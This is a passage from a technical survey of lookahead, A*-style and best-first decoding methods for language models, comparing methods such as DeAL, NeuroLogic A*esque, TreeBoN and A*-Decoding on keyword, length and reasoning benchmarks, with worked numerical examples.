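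DeAL uses 32 tokens on the same benchmark because its all-or-nothing keyword test needs more text. Five tokens into a sentence that needs four keywords, nearly every lookahead would fail the test, so h could not distinguish between the candidates.

The ten-word limit on summaries requires a long horizon for another reason. Huang and colleagues found that 32 tokens cover about eleven words and the closing punctuation in their data, just enough to tell a summary that stops in time from one that runs on. With a five-token lookahead, every candidate at the start of the summary would pass. For faithfulness, Wan and colleagues run each lookahead to the end of the summary because the available metrics are designed for complete summaries.

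The horizon must therefore be long enough for good and bad candidates to get different scores, so the 5 to 7 tokens from CommonGen do not indicate what horizon to use with a length limit or a reward model.

### Scoring the prefix by itself

A horizon of zero takes the least computation, since the decoder applies h directly to the unfinished text. Wan and colleagues tried this with BS-Fact, which measures how closely a summary's content matches the source. On CNN/DM, greedy decoding had a BS-Fact score of 93.15. Guiding it by the BS-Fact score of the prefix alone did not improve the result (93.13), while guiding it by the scores of complete lookaheads raised it to 93.90. On XSum, a separate error detector flagged 65.4% of summaries from greedy decoding, 64.1% with prefix scores and 60.5% with complete lookaheads.

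Reward models are especially risky to use on partial responses, because they are usually trained on complete ones. Some faster versions of best-of-N nonetheless assume that a response with a low reward early on will end with a low reward, so they stop generating it. *TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption on responses of up to 192 tokens to a single prompt. It scored each response at a third of its length and again at the end, and found barely any correlation between the two rewards. The correlation hardly improved when the partial response ended at a natural break in meaning.

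One prompt is weak evidence for a general rule, but the sentence-by-sentence scores show how the errors can arise. In one answer about statistical variance, the reward fell by 6.13 after the sentence "To estimate the variance of a variable, you can use the following formula:". It rose by 0.56 after the formula and by 4.12 when the answer began to explain the symbols. An answer that stops at the colon is incomplete, but the sentence works well when the formula follows. Best-of-N selection chose this answer, whereas a search that compared prefixes at the colon might have discarded it.

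Qiu and colleagues also ran their tree search with an ordinary reward model scoring the partial responses. GPT-4 preferred the results to those of best-of-N with equal computation in 50.5% to 53% of comparisons, depending on the length limit. The standard error was 2.9 points, so this is close to a tie. The search did better, at least for shorter responses, when the scores came from a preference-trained model that can rate text token by token.

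### How much a few rollouts help

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues prove a theorem about lookahead and run a large experiment. They use sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps a population of weighted partial texts, called particles. The decoder extends all the particles, updates their weights and occasionally resamples, copying particles with high weights and dropping those with low ones.

The reward enters as a series of factors, each of which rates the text up to some point. In the simplest version, where the model proposes tokens from the same distribution that the target uses, the weight of a finished text is the product of all its factors. Partway through, the decoder knows only W, the product so far. It can use W as it stands, which ignores the future, or multiply it by L, the expected product of the factors still to come. The theorem shows that W · L is exactly the expected final weight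 given the text so far. An expected value is the best guess in the mean-square sense, so no other weight computed from the same prefix has a smaller mean-square error. The errors are:

- exact lookahead: V, the variance that no prefix can remove
- no lookahead: V + E[W² (L − 1)²]
- lookahead estimated from J rollouts: at most V + E[W² C] / J, where C bounds the variance of a single rollout

The extra error from estimating L therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/J, but a few rollouts are not always better than none. In the earlier example with a factor of exp(2 · reward), a continuation contributes either 1 or 7.39, and L is 4.19. Ignoring the future means using 1 in place of 4.19, a squared error of 10.2. A single rollout gives 1 or 7.39 at random, with a variance of 10.2, so its expected squared error is the same. Averaging two rollouts halves that error. If a share q of the continuations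 earned the reward, lookahead would need more than (1 − q)/q rollouts to have a smaller error than ignoring the future. For q = 5%, that means more than 19 rollouts.

The theorem also concerns the error in the weights, which doesn't directly measure the quality of the text. If L were 4.19 for every particle, the weights without lookahead would all be wrong by the same factor. Resampling would then work as well as it does with lookahead, because it depends only on relative weights.

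The algorithm in the experiment uses lookahead sparingly. It keeps 16 particles and extends them in blocks of 64 tokens for code and 512 for mathematics and science. The resampling weights don't include estimates of future reward. After resampling, the algorithm selects duplicated particles with low rewards and proposes a new last block for each. It then generates two rollouts from each version, old and new, to estimate future reward, and accepts the new version with a probability that depends on those estimates. This accept-or-reject step is known as a Metropolis–Hastings move.

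The comparison below covers three models with seven billion parameters each. HumanEval contains short Python problems, MATH500 contains competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains difficult multiple-choice science questions. Each entry gives the percentage of correct answers for the same sampler without lookahead or Metropolis–Hastings moves, followed by the percentage for the full method.

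| Model | HumanEval | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.7 → 87.8 | 71.0 → 79.0 | 32.3 → 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 75.0 → 85.4 | 75.6 → 78.2 | 38.4 → 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 62.8 → 78.1 | 51.6 → 60.4 | 38.8 → 42.4 |

The gains of 9.1, 10.4 and 15.3 points on HumanEval are large, and every entry improves. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues credit them to lookahead, but the weaker sampler lacks both rollouts and a second chance for poor particles. The comparison doesn't include a version that proposes new blocks and judges them without rollouts, which would separate the two effects.

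On HumanEval, unit tests guide the search and also decide whether the final program is correct. The result shows what lookahead can do with a nearly perfect guiding reward, which nobody has for harmlessness. On 82 of the problems, the full method reached 94% at about 144,000 tokens per problem, while best-of-N levelled off at 73%. But best-of-N ranked its programs by the model's log-probability. If it had used the unit tests too, it could have kept any program that passed them and would have been a much harder baseline to beat.

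### Likelihood as the only guide

Lookahead can also help when the text has no separate requirement to meet. The heuristic is then the log-probability of the lookahead itself. Lu and colleagues tested this on RocStories by having a fine-tuned GPT-2 continue short stories from their first sentences. Human raters scored 100 stories on a three-point scale.

| Lookahead | Overall score with beam search | Overall score with top-k sampling |
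|---|---|---|
| None | 2.32 | 2.15 |
| Greedy | 2.57 | 2.47 |
| Beam | 2.63 | 2.34 |
| Sampled | 2.57 | 2.44 |

All the types of lookahead helped. With beam search the stories also became more varied, and beam lookahead raised the number of distinct three-word sequences from about 34,100 to 35,000. Lu and colleagues suspect that each decoder does best with lookaheads that resemble its own future output. A beam lookahead predicts what beam search will write next, while the less probable greedy continuation is closer to what top-k sampling produces. By that reasoning, sampled lookahead should suit top-k sampling at least as well as greedy lookahead does, and it came within 0.03 of it.

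Greedy search can miss the most probable text. Sampling has a similar problem, because favouring probable tokens differs from favouring probable texts, a distinction reflected in the two sampling targets of Markovic-Voronov and colleagues. Suppose that token A has probability 0.6 and ten equally likely continuations, while token B has probability 0.4 and only one. Squaring the token probabilities and rescaling them, as a lower sampling temperature does, raises A's probability to 0.69. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts instead gives 0.0036 for each of A's ten texts and 0.16 for B's one, so B's probability after rescaling is 0.82. The second calculation requires information about what follows each token.

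Code has clear cases of this kind, because starting a line with "return" where a loop should begin can make the rest of the program wrong. In *AdaDec*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined 46 failed programs and marked where each one first departed from a correct solution. The correct token was often the model's second or third choice. The model was also more uncertain at these points, with a mean entropy of 1.39, compared with 0.30 elsewhere. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Their decoder therefore runs a lookahead only where entropy is high, which is 6.75% of steps on average, and ranks the candidate tokens by the likelihood of what follows. It solved up to 20.9 percentage points more problems than greedy decoding.

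*Martingale Foresight Sampling* (Li, He et al., 2026) applies the idea to whole steps of reasoning. The decoder keeps eight partial solutions and simulates eight futures for each. The quality F of a partial solution is the probability the model gives to its simulated future, and the value of a new step is the expected increase in F, averaged over the simulated futures. The name comes from probability theory, where a martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one, like a gambler's money in a fair game. The method looks for partial solutions whose F tends to rise, drops those that fall far behind the best, and stops looking ahead once no step is expected to increase F. The decoder then completes the remaining solutions and selects the final answer by a vote among them.

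Subtracting the old F affects the ranking only between steps that extend different paths, since steps that extend the same path share the same old F. A step that raises F from 0.1 to 0.3 scores higher than one that raises it from 0.8 to 0.82, even though the second path is far more promising.

With Llama-3.1-8B, the method averaged 60.2% on six reasoning benchmarks. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning averaged 44.9% with about 1/33 of the computation. The closest competitor, φ-Decoding, which adds a score for agreement among the simulated futures, reached 59.5% but used almost 50% more computation than the method. When Li and colleagues replaced only φ-Decoding's scoring rule with their own, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 37.2% to 38.2%, a gain of five problems. The theory seems to contribute more to efficiency than to accuracy.

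Li and colleagues' own check of the theory is also less favourable than they suggest. Correct solutions had an average advantage of −0.458 per step and incorrect ones −1.027. Both figures are negative, so even correct solutions drifted downward, though more slowly, which does not support their claim that good reasoning drifts upward. The measure can still separate good paths from bad ones. It relies on the model's confidence being a fair guide to correctness, and they expect it to suit problems with a definite answer better than open-ended writing.

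Very predictable text becomes repetitive in open-ended writing, so Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, look ahead at the model's uncertainty. They multiply each token's probability by exp(−αH), where H is the expected entropy over the next four tokens, and fit α on sample texts so that the decoder's uncertainty matches that of real writing. A positive α favours predictable continuations, and a negative α favours varied ones. In story writing, a language model judge preferred the method's results to those of a strong sampling baseline 58% of the time, compared with 54% for top-k sampling. On grade-school mathematics, the method scored 85.4% and greedy search 79.3%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 82 problems, which would make the difference five answers.

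## Beam search, greedy choice or best-first search with backtracking

After scoring the candidates, the decoder must choose which prefixes to extend next. Lu and colleagues use a beam of b prefixes of equal length. At every step, the decoder extends each prefix by one token, and it never returns to a prefix it has dropped. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the decoder keeps one prefix and appends the best of k tokens. This is greedy search with a better score, although they write that their decoder "uses the A\* search algorithm". Neither method keeps a queue of open states.

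A queue helps when an early choice turns out badly. In the earlier two-token example, greedy search takes the token with probability 0.5 and ends with a pair that has probability 0.15. A search with a queue also tries that token first, but the other token is still in the queue with probability 0.4, which is higher than 0.15, so the search goes back to it and finds the pair with probability 0.36. A beam of two also finds that pair because it keeps both tokens. But a beam of width b finds the best sequence only if that sequence's prefix stays among the top b at every step.

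### Why the optimality guarantee is lost

A decoder that discards prefixes may discard the beginning of the best text. Keeping those prefixes in a queue would not be enough to restore A\*'s guarantee of finding the best text, because A\* also needs an admissible heuristic, which here means one that never underestimates the best future score. The score of a rollout to the end of the text may fall below that score and can never exceed it.

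Suppose a prefix has a log-probability of −1 and its best completion would add −2, for a total of −3. A greedy rollout finds a worse completion that adds −4, so the prefix gets a score of −5. If the queue also holds a finished text at −4, the search returns that text and never generates the one that would score −3.

Short lookaheads and small weights make such underestimates rarer. A lookahead of l tokens leaves out the log-probability of later tokens, which raises the estimate. A weight below 1 also raises a negative estimate by moving it towards zero. In the example, a weight of 0.6 turns −4 into −2.4, which is still too low, while a weight of 0.5 gives exactly −2.

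Jinnai, Morimura and Honda (2023), in *On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation*, used an exact search to find the highest log-probability that any d further tokens can add. This lookahead estimate is admissible for log-probability, meaning it is never too low, because later tokens can only reduce the sum. With a beam of five, decoding took 54 seconds per sentence at d = 2 and 103 at d = 3, compared with 2 seconds for ordinary beam search. Because the decoder still keeps a beam, it can't guarantee the most probable text.

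DeAL's formula also differs from A\* in that its h scores the prefix and lookahead together, not just the part still to come. This makes sense for a reward such as harmlessness, which depends on the finished text and so is still to be earned at every prefix. But the formula counts the log-probability of the remaining tokens as zero. That doesn't matter while all candidates have the same length, but in a queue with prefixes of different lengths it would favour short ones. At an average log-probability of −1 per token, a five-token prefix would score ten points more than a fifteen-token prefix with an equally good lookahead.

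The formula's reward term can be too low because it comes from a single lookahead. DeAL's keyword test gives 0 or 1, and missing words can always still appear, so the only safe estimate for an unfinished prefix is 1. That estimate is the same for every unfinished prefix, so, like a heuristic of zero, it gives the search no guidance.

Admissibility is easier to prove when a problem has exact rules. In automated planning, *LeanPlan* (2026) combines heuristics generated by language models with admissibility proofs checked by the proof assistant Lean. A\* then returns an optimal plan for every task that meets the proof's assumptions, however large the task. No comparable rules determine how a reward model will score a response that the decoder has not yet written.

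### What a queue can guarantee

*Best-First Beam Search* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) proves that a queue can still offer a weaker guarantee, which is to return exactly what beam search would return, with fewer calls to the model. The paper describes beam search and A\* as special cases of one general algorithm, and the two lookahead decoders also fit that description.

| Method | Which prefix comes next | Prefixes extended per length | Heuristic | Guaranteed result |
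|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeAL as tested | shortest | 1 | reward of a lookahead | none |
| NeuroLogic A\*esque | shortest | b | probability of a missing phrase | none |
| Beam search | shortest | b | zero | none |
| Best-first beam search | highest score | at most b | zero | the output of beam search |
| A\* | highest score | no limit | any admissible one | the highest-scoring text |

The proof relies on log-probability never rising as a text grows. When a finished text reaches the top of the queue, no continuation of the other entries can score higher, so the search can stop. Once the search has extended b prefixes of a given length, it can also delete all shorter ones, because beam search would drop their continuations anyway. In German–English translation, this cut the average number of model calls from 229 to 169 with a beam of 10, and from 9,770 to 1,168 with a beam of 500. The savings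 are modest at ordinary widths, and the queue needs more memory than a beam.

The guarantee doesn't extend to decoders with lookahead. Meister and colleagues point out that a poor heuristic can cause the decoder to discard prefixes that beam search would have kept. When they used a heuristic to favour longer translations, the output often differed from that of beam search with the same scoring function, although BLEU improved.

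Without the limit per length, a queue may never finish a text. After seven tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, a prefix scores −4.85. An untried first token with a probability of 0.01 scores −4.61, so the search goes back to the beginning. *Best-k Search Algorithm for Neural Text Generation* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) tested plain best-first search on summarization. With as many model calls as greedy search, best-first search failed to finish any summary for 58.1% of the inputs. With as many calls as beam search with a width of ten, it failed for 3.0%, but each input took 13.7 seconds, compared with 0.7 for beam search.

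Much of that delay occurs because the search extends one prefix from the queue at a time, while graphics processors are efficient when they process many at once. Xu and colleagues therefore take several prefixes from the queue together and lower the scores of those that have waited longest, so the search tends to continue with recent ones. *Massive-scale Decoding for Text Generation using Lattices* (2021) instead extends each new path until it reaches the end token.

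### When the best-scoring text is a bad text

The highest-scoring text isn't reliably good, so losing the guarantee of finding it matters less. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. Their search abandons a prefix once its log-probability falls below that of the best finished translation, which is safe because adding tokens can't raise it. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. A beam of ten missed the most probable translation in 57.7% of cases, which let it avoid the empty translations and reach a BLEU score of 30.3, compared with 2.1 for exact search.

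*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows that a better model does not necessarily solve this problem. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good possible abstracts, and a share ε of the training examples contains one of ten junk texts instead. A model that learns this distribution perfectly spreads nearly all its probability over the good abstracts, so each gets very little. A junk text is then the most probable output unless ε is below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. Exact search can therefore return a junk text even when ε is so small that sampling would almost never produce one.

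Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact search on seven-billion-parameter models. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of prompts with the base LLaMA model, and for 16% and 7.7% with two versions fine-tuned to answer users. These models are old, but the argument about junk texts doesn't depend on model quality.

A requirement can exclude some of the bad texts. When Yoshida and colleagues fixed a translation's length, at values up to twelve tokens, the most probable text was usually fluent if that length was long enough. A minimum length worked less well for Stahlberg and Byrne, who found that many translations were still too short when they had to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence.

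Keyword requirements also exclude the empty text, but DeAL's ten-word limit on summaries allows it, so a search that perfectly maximized log-probability plus the length reward could well return an empty summary. Before making the search stronger, a developer should check that the objective rejects empty, truncated and copied text. More search can hurt quality even at moderate depths. On 100 English–French sentences, Jinnai and colleagues got the highest BLEU by looking two tokens ahead, although looking three tokens ahead produced more probable translations.

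### A\*-Decoding

A\*-Decoding does keep a queue. Chatziveroglou applies the method to mathematics problems, where a state is a partial solution and an action adds a stretch of reasoning. A process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution, gives each state s a quality r(s) between 0 and 1. Like the original A\*, the method minimises costs, with the heuristic h(s) = 1 − r(s).

```
a_star_decoding(prompt):
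    put the prompt in the queue with g = 0 and f = h(prompt)
    repeat:
        take out the state s with the lowest f
        if s is finished: return it
        if s is at the maximum depth: write the rest and return it
        sample k continuations of s
        for each new state s':
            skip s' if its depth is full or it fails a quality threshold
            g(s') = g(s) + max(0, h(s) − h(s'))
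            f(s') = g(s') + h(s')
            put s' in the queue
```

The cost g grows when quality improves. Chatziveroglou compares an improvement to ground covered on the way to a destination. The effect on f follows from a single step:

f(s′) − f(s) = max(0, h(s) − h(s′)) + h(s′) − h(s) = max(0, h(s′) − h(s))

If quality improves, g rises by exactly as much as h falls, and f stays the same. If quality worsens, g stays the same and f rises with h. Adding up the steps from the prompt s₀ gives

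f(sₙ) = h(s₀) + Σ max(0, h(sᵢ) − h(sᵢ₋₁)).

So f is the starting h plus the sum of all later worsenings. Improvements never lower it, as these invented paths show:

| Quality r along the path | g | h at the end | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 → 0.5 → 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 → 0.7 → 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 → 0.9 → 0.8 → 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.6 |

A path that rises from 0.5 to 0.9 ties with one that stays at 0.5, and the pseudocode has no rule for breaking ties. A path that reaches 0.95 after one small dip ranks below both.

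On a straight road this cancellation is correct, because each kilometre driven adds one to g and subtracts one from h, and all routes end at the same place, where h is zero. Solutions, however, end at different levels of quality, and f reflects little of this difference. Since f never falls along a path, an unlimited search over a fixed set of continuations would return the finished solution with the smallest sum of drops in quality along its path. A\*-Decoding therefore has the mechanism of A\*, but it optimises for steady quality rather than final quality.

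The limits on the search also weaken the mechanism. The queue accepts at most five states at each depth, in order of arrival rather than quality. The recommended setting samples 16 continuations of a state, enough to fill the next depth. If the search then returns to another state at the earlier depth, the queue has no room for that state's continuations unless the quality threshold left places free. Taken literally, this rule allows very little backtracking. Chatziveroglou also tried limits of 10 and 20 with a small Llama model, but five gave the best accuracy and used the fewest tokens.

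The next table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500 and on AIME 2024, a set of 30 harder competition problems. Best-of-N and particle filtering, a form of sequential Monte Carlo, each used 64 generations.

| Model | Best-of-N | Particle filtering | A\*-Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.4 / 3.3 | 64.0 / 10.0 | 64.4 / 13.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.6 / 10.0 | 77.0 / 16.6 | 76.4 / 16.6 |
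| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.2 / 20.0 | 79.8 / 16.6 | 83.0 / 16.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.4 / 36.6 | 87.0 / 23.3 | 88.2 / 30.0 |

With the Llama models, A\*-Decoding is much more accurate than best-of-N on MATH500 and about as accurate as particle filtering. With the Qwen models, best-of-N is the most accurate method on both MATH500 and AIME, though it uses 36% to 45% more tokens than A\*-Decoding on MATH500. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so most of the gaps on that benchmark amount to one or two problems.

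Chatziveroglou reports using up to three times fewer tokens and about 30% fewer passes through the reward model. In the two token comparisons he details, the saving is about half. The smaller Llama model needed 18,000 tokens per problem to pass 50% on MATH500, compared with 32,000 for best-of-N, and the larger one needed 8,000 to reach 70%, compared with 17,000. These counts exclude the reward model's computation, and that model has seven billion parameters even when it guides a model with one billion. A reward model with 1.5 billion parameters did much worse at every token budget.

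### Later work and the choice of procedure

Later work on A\*-like search and backtracking has focused on reasoning. *BFS-PO* (2026) goes back to uncertain tokens in the best solution so far and looks for a shorter correct solution, while *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (2026) trains models to write out efficient search traces. For code, *TreeCoder* (2025) separates the decoding procedure from the constraints so developers can combine and tune the two. For human preferences, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two main approaches, choosing among complete responses and adjusting next-token probabilities, neither of which uses a queue.

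For required keywords, the closest successor is *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (Papay and Klinger, 2026), which adds an A\*-like estimate to grid beam search. Grid beam search compares prefixes that contain the same number of required words, which favours those that used the common words first. The new method subtracts a penalty for the words still missing, based on how often the model writes each word overall. Suppose "man" has an overall probability of 0.01 and "javelin" 0.00001. A prefix that still lacks "man" loses 4.6 points and one that lacks "javelin" loses 11.5, so the penalty favours using the difficult word early. A\*esque's heuristic, by contrast, counts only the easiest missing phrase.

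This estimate isn't admissible, because a rare word can be very likely in the right context. Papay and Klinger point out that this doesn't matter for beam search, which doesn't guarantee an optimal result anyway. On CommonGen, with a Llama model whose prompt did not include the keywords, the average log-probability of the output rose by more than one, which makes a typical sentence at least 2.7 times as probable. Decoding took about as long as before, because the estimate needs no lookahead. Higher probability does not prove that the sentences are better, and early tests with the keywords in the prompt gave erratic results.

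A beam with groups is therefore a good starting point for keywords, since it keeps different partial solutions and processes them together. A single path is more practical for a reward model that needs long lookaheads, because trying k tokens after each of b prefixes takes b times as many lookaheads per step. A queue is worth trying when a text has a few natural stopping points, such as the steps of a proof, and the scorer can judge unfinished work reliably. Its scores must also be comparable across prefixes of different lengths. For A\*-Decoding, a simple first experiment would be to rank states by h alone, which at least puts a solution scored 0.9 ahead of one scored 0.5.

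## Meeting keyword, terminology and length requirements

NeuroLogic and NeuroLogic A\*esque use the same clauses, pruning and groups, so comparing their results shows what lookahead adds. Lu and colleagues did this on four tasks whose requirements a program can check. They measured coverage, the average percentage of the required words, terms or facts that the text contains. Lookahead improved the text in all four tasks, but it raised coverage by more than three percentage points only in question writing. The table gives the results without and with greedy lookahead.

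| Task | Language model | Coverage | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonGen | GPT-2, fine-tuned | 97.7 → 97.8 | 26.7 → 28.2 |
| CommonGen | GPT-2, no task training | 96.7 → 97.1 | 24.7 → 28.6 |
| Translation with required terms | small translation model | 95.1 → 95.8 | 26.5 → 26.7 |
| Translation with required terms | Marian, a stronger translation model | 97.1 → 97.2 | 33.4 → 33.7 |
| Sentences from data tables | GPT-2, fine-tuned on 0.1% of the data | 97.6 → 100 | 47.6 → 49.2 |
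| Question writing | GPT-2, no task training | 90.6 → 100 | 11.2 → 14.7 |

### Better sentences with the same words

On CommonGen, even the older constrained decoders include nearly all the required words. With the fine-tuned GPT-2, grid beam search covers 97.4% of them, but human raters gave its sentences only 2.01 overall on a three-point scale. NeuroLogic's sentences scored 2.50, or 2.59 with greedy lookahead. For the words cut, piece, use and wood, NeuroLogic generated "Piece of wood used for cutting," which covers all four words but isn't a sentence. With lookahead, it generated "A man cuts a piece of wood using a circular saw." For dog, scrub, soap and water, NeuroLogic's output described a dog scrubbing its own paws, while the output with lookahead described a man scrubbing the dog.

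The gain was larger for GPT-2 without task training, whose rating rose from 2.50 to 2.70, higher than that of any decoder in the comparison that used the fine-tuned model. Lu and colleagues suggest that lookahead helps more when the model hasn't already learned the task from examples. The fine-tuned model still scored higher on SPICE (30.8 to 29.6), which compares the objects and relations in a sentence with those in human references. The ratings cover only 100 examples, so the result doesn't prove that lookahead can replace training in general.

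In translation, NeuroLogic achieved most of the improvement without lookahead. The test has 414 English sentences, and each translation must use one or more German terms from a European Union terminology database. Without any constraint, the small model used 76.3% of the terms. An older constrained decoder reached 82.0%, and a model trained to follow terminology reached 94.5%. NeuroLogic reached 95.1% without such training, and lookahead added 0.7 points. The gain from lookahead was larger on sentences with at least two required terms, from 93.7% to 96.5%, but there were only 36 such sentences, so a few terms could account for it.

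When generating text from data tables, lookahead improved BLEU most when the model had been fine-tuned on very little data. After fine-tuning on 0.1% of the training data, GPT-2 with ordinary beam search included 73.6% of the facts in a table. Two older constrained decoders raised this to 91.6% and 94.1%, but their BLEU scores fell below that of beam search. NeuroLogic improved both measures, and lookahead improved them further. Lookahead added 1.6 BLEU points to NeuroLogic with 0.1% of the data, 1.1 points with 0.5%, and about half a point with 1% or 5%.

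Question writing is the one task where coverage had much room to rise. For example, the decoder may have to write a question containing "Nevada", "desert" and "border". A question word and a suitable verb must come before most of the keywords, and some openings leave no natural place for them. Lookahead probably helps the decoder choose an opening that leaves room for the keywords. The human rating rose from 2.51 to 2.76 along with coverage.

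### DeAL's all-or-nothing keyword test

Huang and colleagues also used CommonGen, with three to five keywords per sentence, but with models that can follow instructions. The prompt asked for the keywords both with and without the search, so the comparison shows what the search adds to a request. It examined ten candidates per step with lookaheads of 32 tokens, and other forms of a word counted as matches. (Nakshatri and colleagues later ran CommonGen with a draft model writing the lookaheads.)

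The last column of the table is calculated from the other two. For Falcon with the prompt alone, 38% of sentences missed at least one keyword. These sentences contributed 0.88 − 0.62 = 0.26 to partial coverage, so they contained about 0.26 / 0.38 = 68% of their keywords on average. The column is approximate because the published figures have only two decimals.

| Model | Full coverage | Partial coverage | Keywords in incomplete sentences |
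|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B-instruct | 0.62 → 0.80 | 0.88 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.70 |
| MPT-7B-instruct | 0.71 → 0.85 | 0.91 → 0.96 | 0.69 → 0.73 |
| Dolly-v2-3B | 0.30 → 0.51 | 0.65 → 0.79 | 0.50 → 0.57 |

Full keyword coverage rose by 14 to 21 points, and the weakest model gained the most. Sentences that were still missing keywords hardly improved, as one would expect, because DeAL's heuristic has no effect until at least one lookahead contains every keyword.

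Suppose a sentence needs four keywords, and three candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their lookaheads contain one, two and three of the keywords. DeAL's test gives all three a zero, so the decoder takes the most probable token, which has the worst lookahead. If h is the fraction of keywords present and λ is 4, each keyword adds one point:

| Probability | Keywords in lookahead | Score, all-or-nothing | Score, fractional |
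|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 of 4 | −0.69 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 2 of 4 | −1.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 3 of 4 | −1.61 | 1.39 |

With the fractional score, the decoder picks the third candidate. At the next step, it starts from a continuation that lacks only one keyword, and changing a single token may be enough to add it. The search can work toward the requirement one word at a time instead of finding a complete solution by chance.

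Lookaheads improve keyword coverage less than independent attempts would. Dolly used every required keyword 30% of the time from the prompt alone. Ten independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once 97% of the time, but a search with ten lookaheads at every step reached only 51%. Some keyword sets are much harder than others, and lookaheads that start from nearly the same prefix tend to omit the same words. With or without the search, every model also used all the keywords less often as their number grew.

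A fractional score also has weaknesses. It favours lookaheads that contain the easy words, even if they leave no good place for the hard one. It also divides the weight among the keywords, so that at λ = 4 the last missing keyword is worth one point rather than four. Adding the two scores would still reward partial progress and would give extra reward for including every keyword. The A\*esque heuristic is even more fine-grained, since it also gives credit for a keyword that nearly appeared.

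Lookahead may also credit a sentence for keywords that appear only after it ends, as one of Huang and colleagues' examples suggests. Asked for a sentence with field, look and stand, Dolly wrote "The field is beautiful today." With DeAL it wrote "A field full of flowers looks beautiful." Neither sentence contains all three words, so both score zero and the test gives no reason to prefer the second. Possibly a lookahead ran past the full stop and picked up "stand" in another sentence. To prevent this, a decoder should cut off each lookahead where the output would end, and only then score it.

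Lu and colleagues' decoder, A\*esque, covered more of the keywords than DeAL did, despite using a much weaker model. It covered 97.1% with off-the-shelf GPT-2, while DeAL covered 79% to 96% with three instruction-following models. The experiments differ in details such as how they select test items and match word forms, so small gaps mean little. But the result is consistent with A\*esque's broader search. A\*esque keeps 20 prefixes, groups them by the keywords already used, and considers about half a million possible extensions per step, whereas DeAL considers ten.

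### Ten-word summaries

Examining few candidates did more harm when the requirement was a length limit. Huang and colleagues asked for summaries of at most ten words for 176 XSum articles. They chose articles whose human-written summary meets that limit, so a solution always exists. The search examined five candidates per step, with lookaheads of 32 tokens. An annotator judged whether each summary was faithful to its article and rated its relevance and coherence from 1 to 5.

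| Model | Method | Within ten words | Faithful | Relevance | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B-instruct | length request in prompt | 0.16 | 0.79 | 4.21 | 4.72 |
| Falcon-7B-instruct | search, no length request | 0.44 | 0.48 | 4.15 | 4.45 |
| Falcon-7B-instruct | both | 0.73 | 0.72 | 4.04 | 4.66 |
| MPT-7B-instruct | length request in prompt | 0.03 | 0.86 | 4.66 | 4.93 |
| MPT-7B-instruct | search, no length request | 0.53 | 0.79 | 4.34 | 4.83 |
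| MPT-7B-instruct | both | 0.53 | 0.86 | 4.31 | 4.97 |

With the request in the prompt, the search raised compliance from 16% to 73% for Falcon and from 3% to 53% for MPT. Both gains are far larger than those for keywords. Without the request, only 48% of Falcon's summaries were faithful.

Huang and colleagues traced this failure to the candidates. Without a request for brevity in the prompt, all five tend to begin long summaries, so the heuristic rewards whichever one leads to an early ending, even a false one. For example, one article is about the poet Rob Donn, who was born in 1714. Without the request, the search produced "1714-died poet's work to be recreated in Strathnaver." This meets the length requirement with eight words, but it turns the poet's year of birth into his year of death. With the request, the search produced "Wall hanging to celebrate Rob Donn's life and work."

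In this problem, which might be called candidate starvation, the heuristic works but none of the candidates it scores leads to a good text that meets the requirement. A larger heuristic weight makes the problem worse, because the decoder then accepts even less probable tokens to get a better heuristic score. Three changes can help. The prompt can state the requirement, as it did in the successful runs. The decoder can examine more candidates, though this requires more lookaheads. It can also add candidates that the requirement suggests, such as the first token of a missing keyword.

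Starvation and an all-or-nothing score can both make every lookahead fail. A developer can tell them apart by checking how close the failed lookaheads came to meeting the requirement. A graded score would help if some came much closer than others, but if all were equally far off, the decoder needs other candidates.

A graded length score could subtract a point for every word over the limit, but this needs a lookahead horizon longer than 32 tokens. Otherwise, a summary that would stop at twelve words looks the same as one that would run to thirty. Another option is to copy the A\*esque heuristic and use the highest probability of the end token at any position within the limit.

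The quality ratings are weak evidence. Nearly all of them are multiples of 1/29, which suggests that the annotator rated about 29 summaries per method. Falcon's drop in faithfulness from 0.79 to 0.48 would then be a difference of nine summaries. Huang and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of quality when they added the search to the length request, but with so few summaries the test could miss a considerable loss. Relevance did fall for both models, as one might expect of shorter summaries. They also tried ChatGPT as a judge, but it rated all the summaries as highly factual, so it would have missed the drop in faithfulness.

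### What current models do when asked

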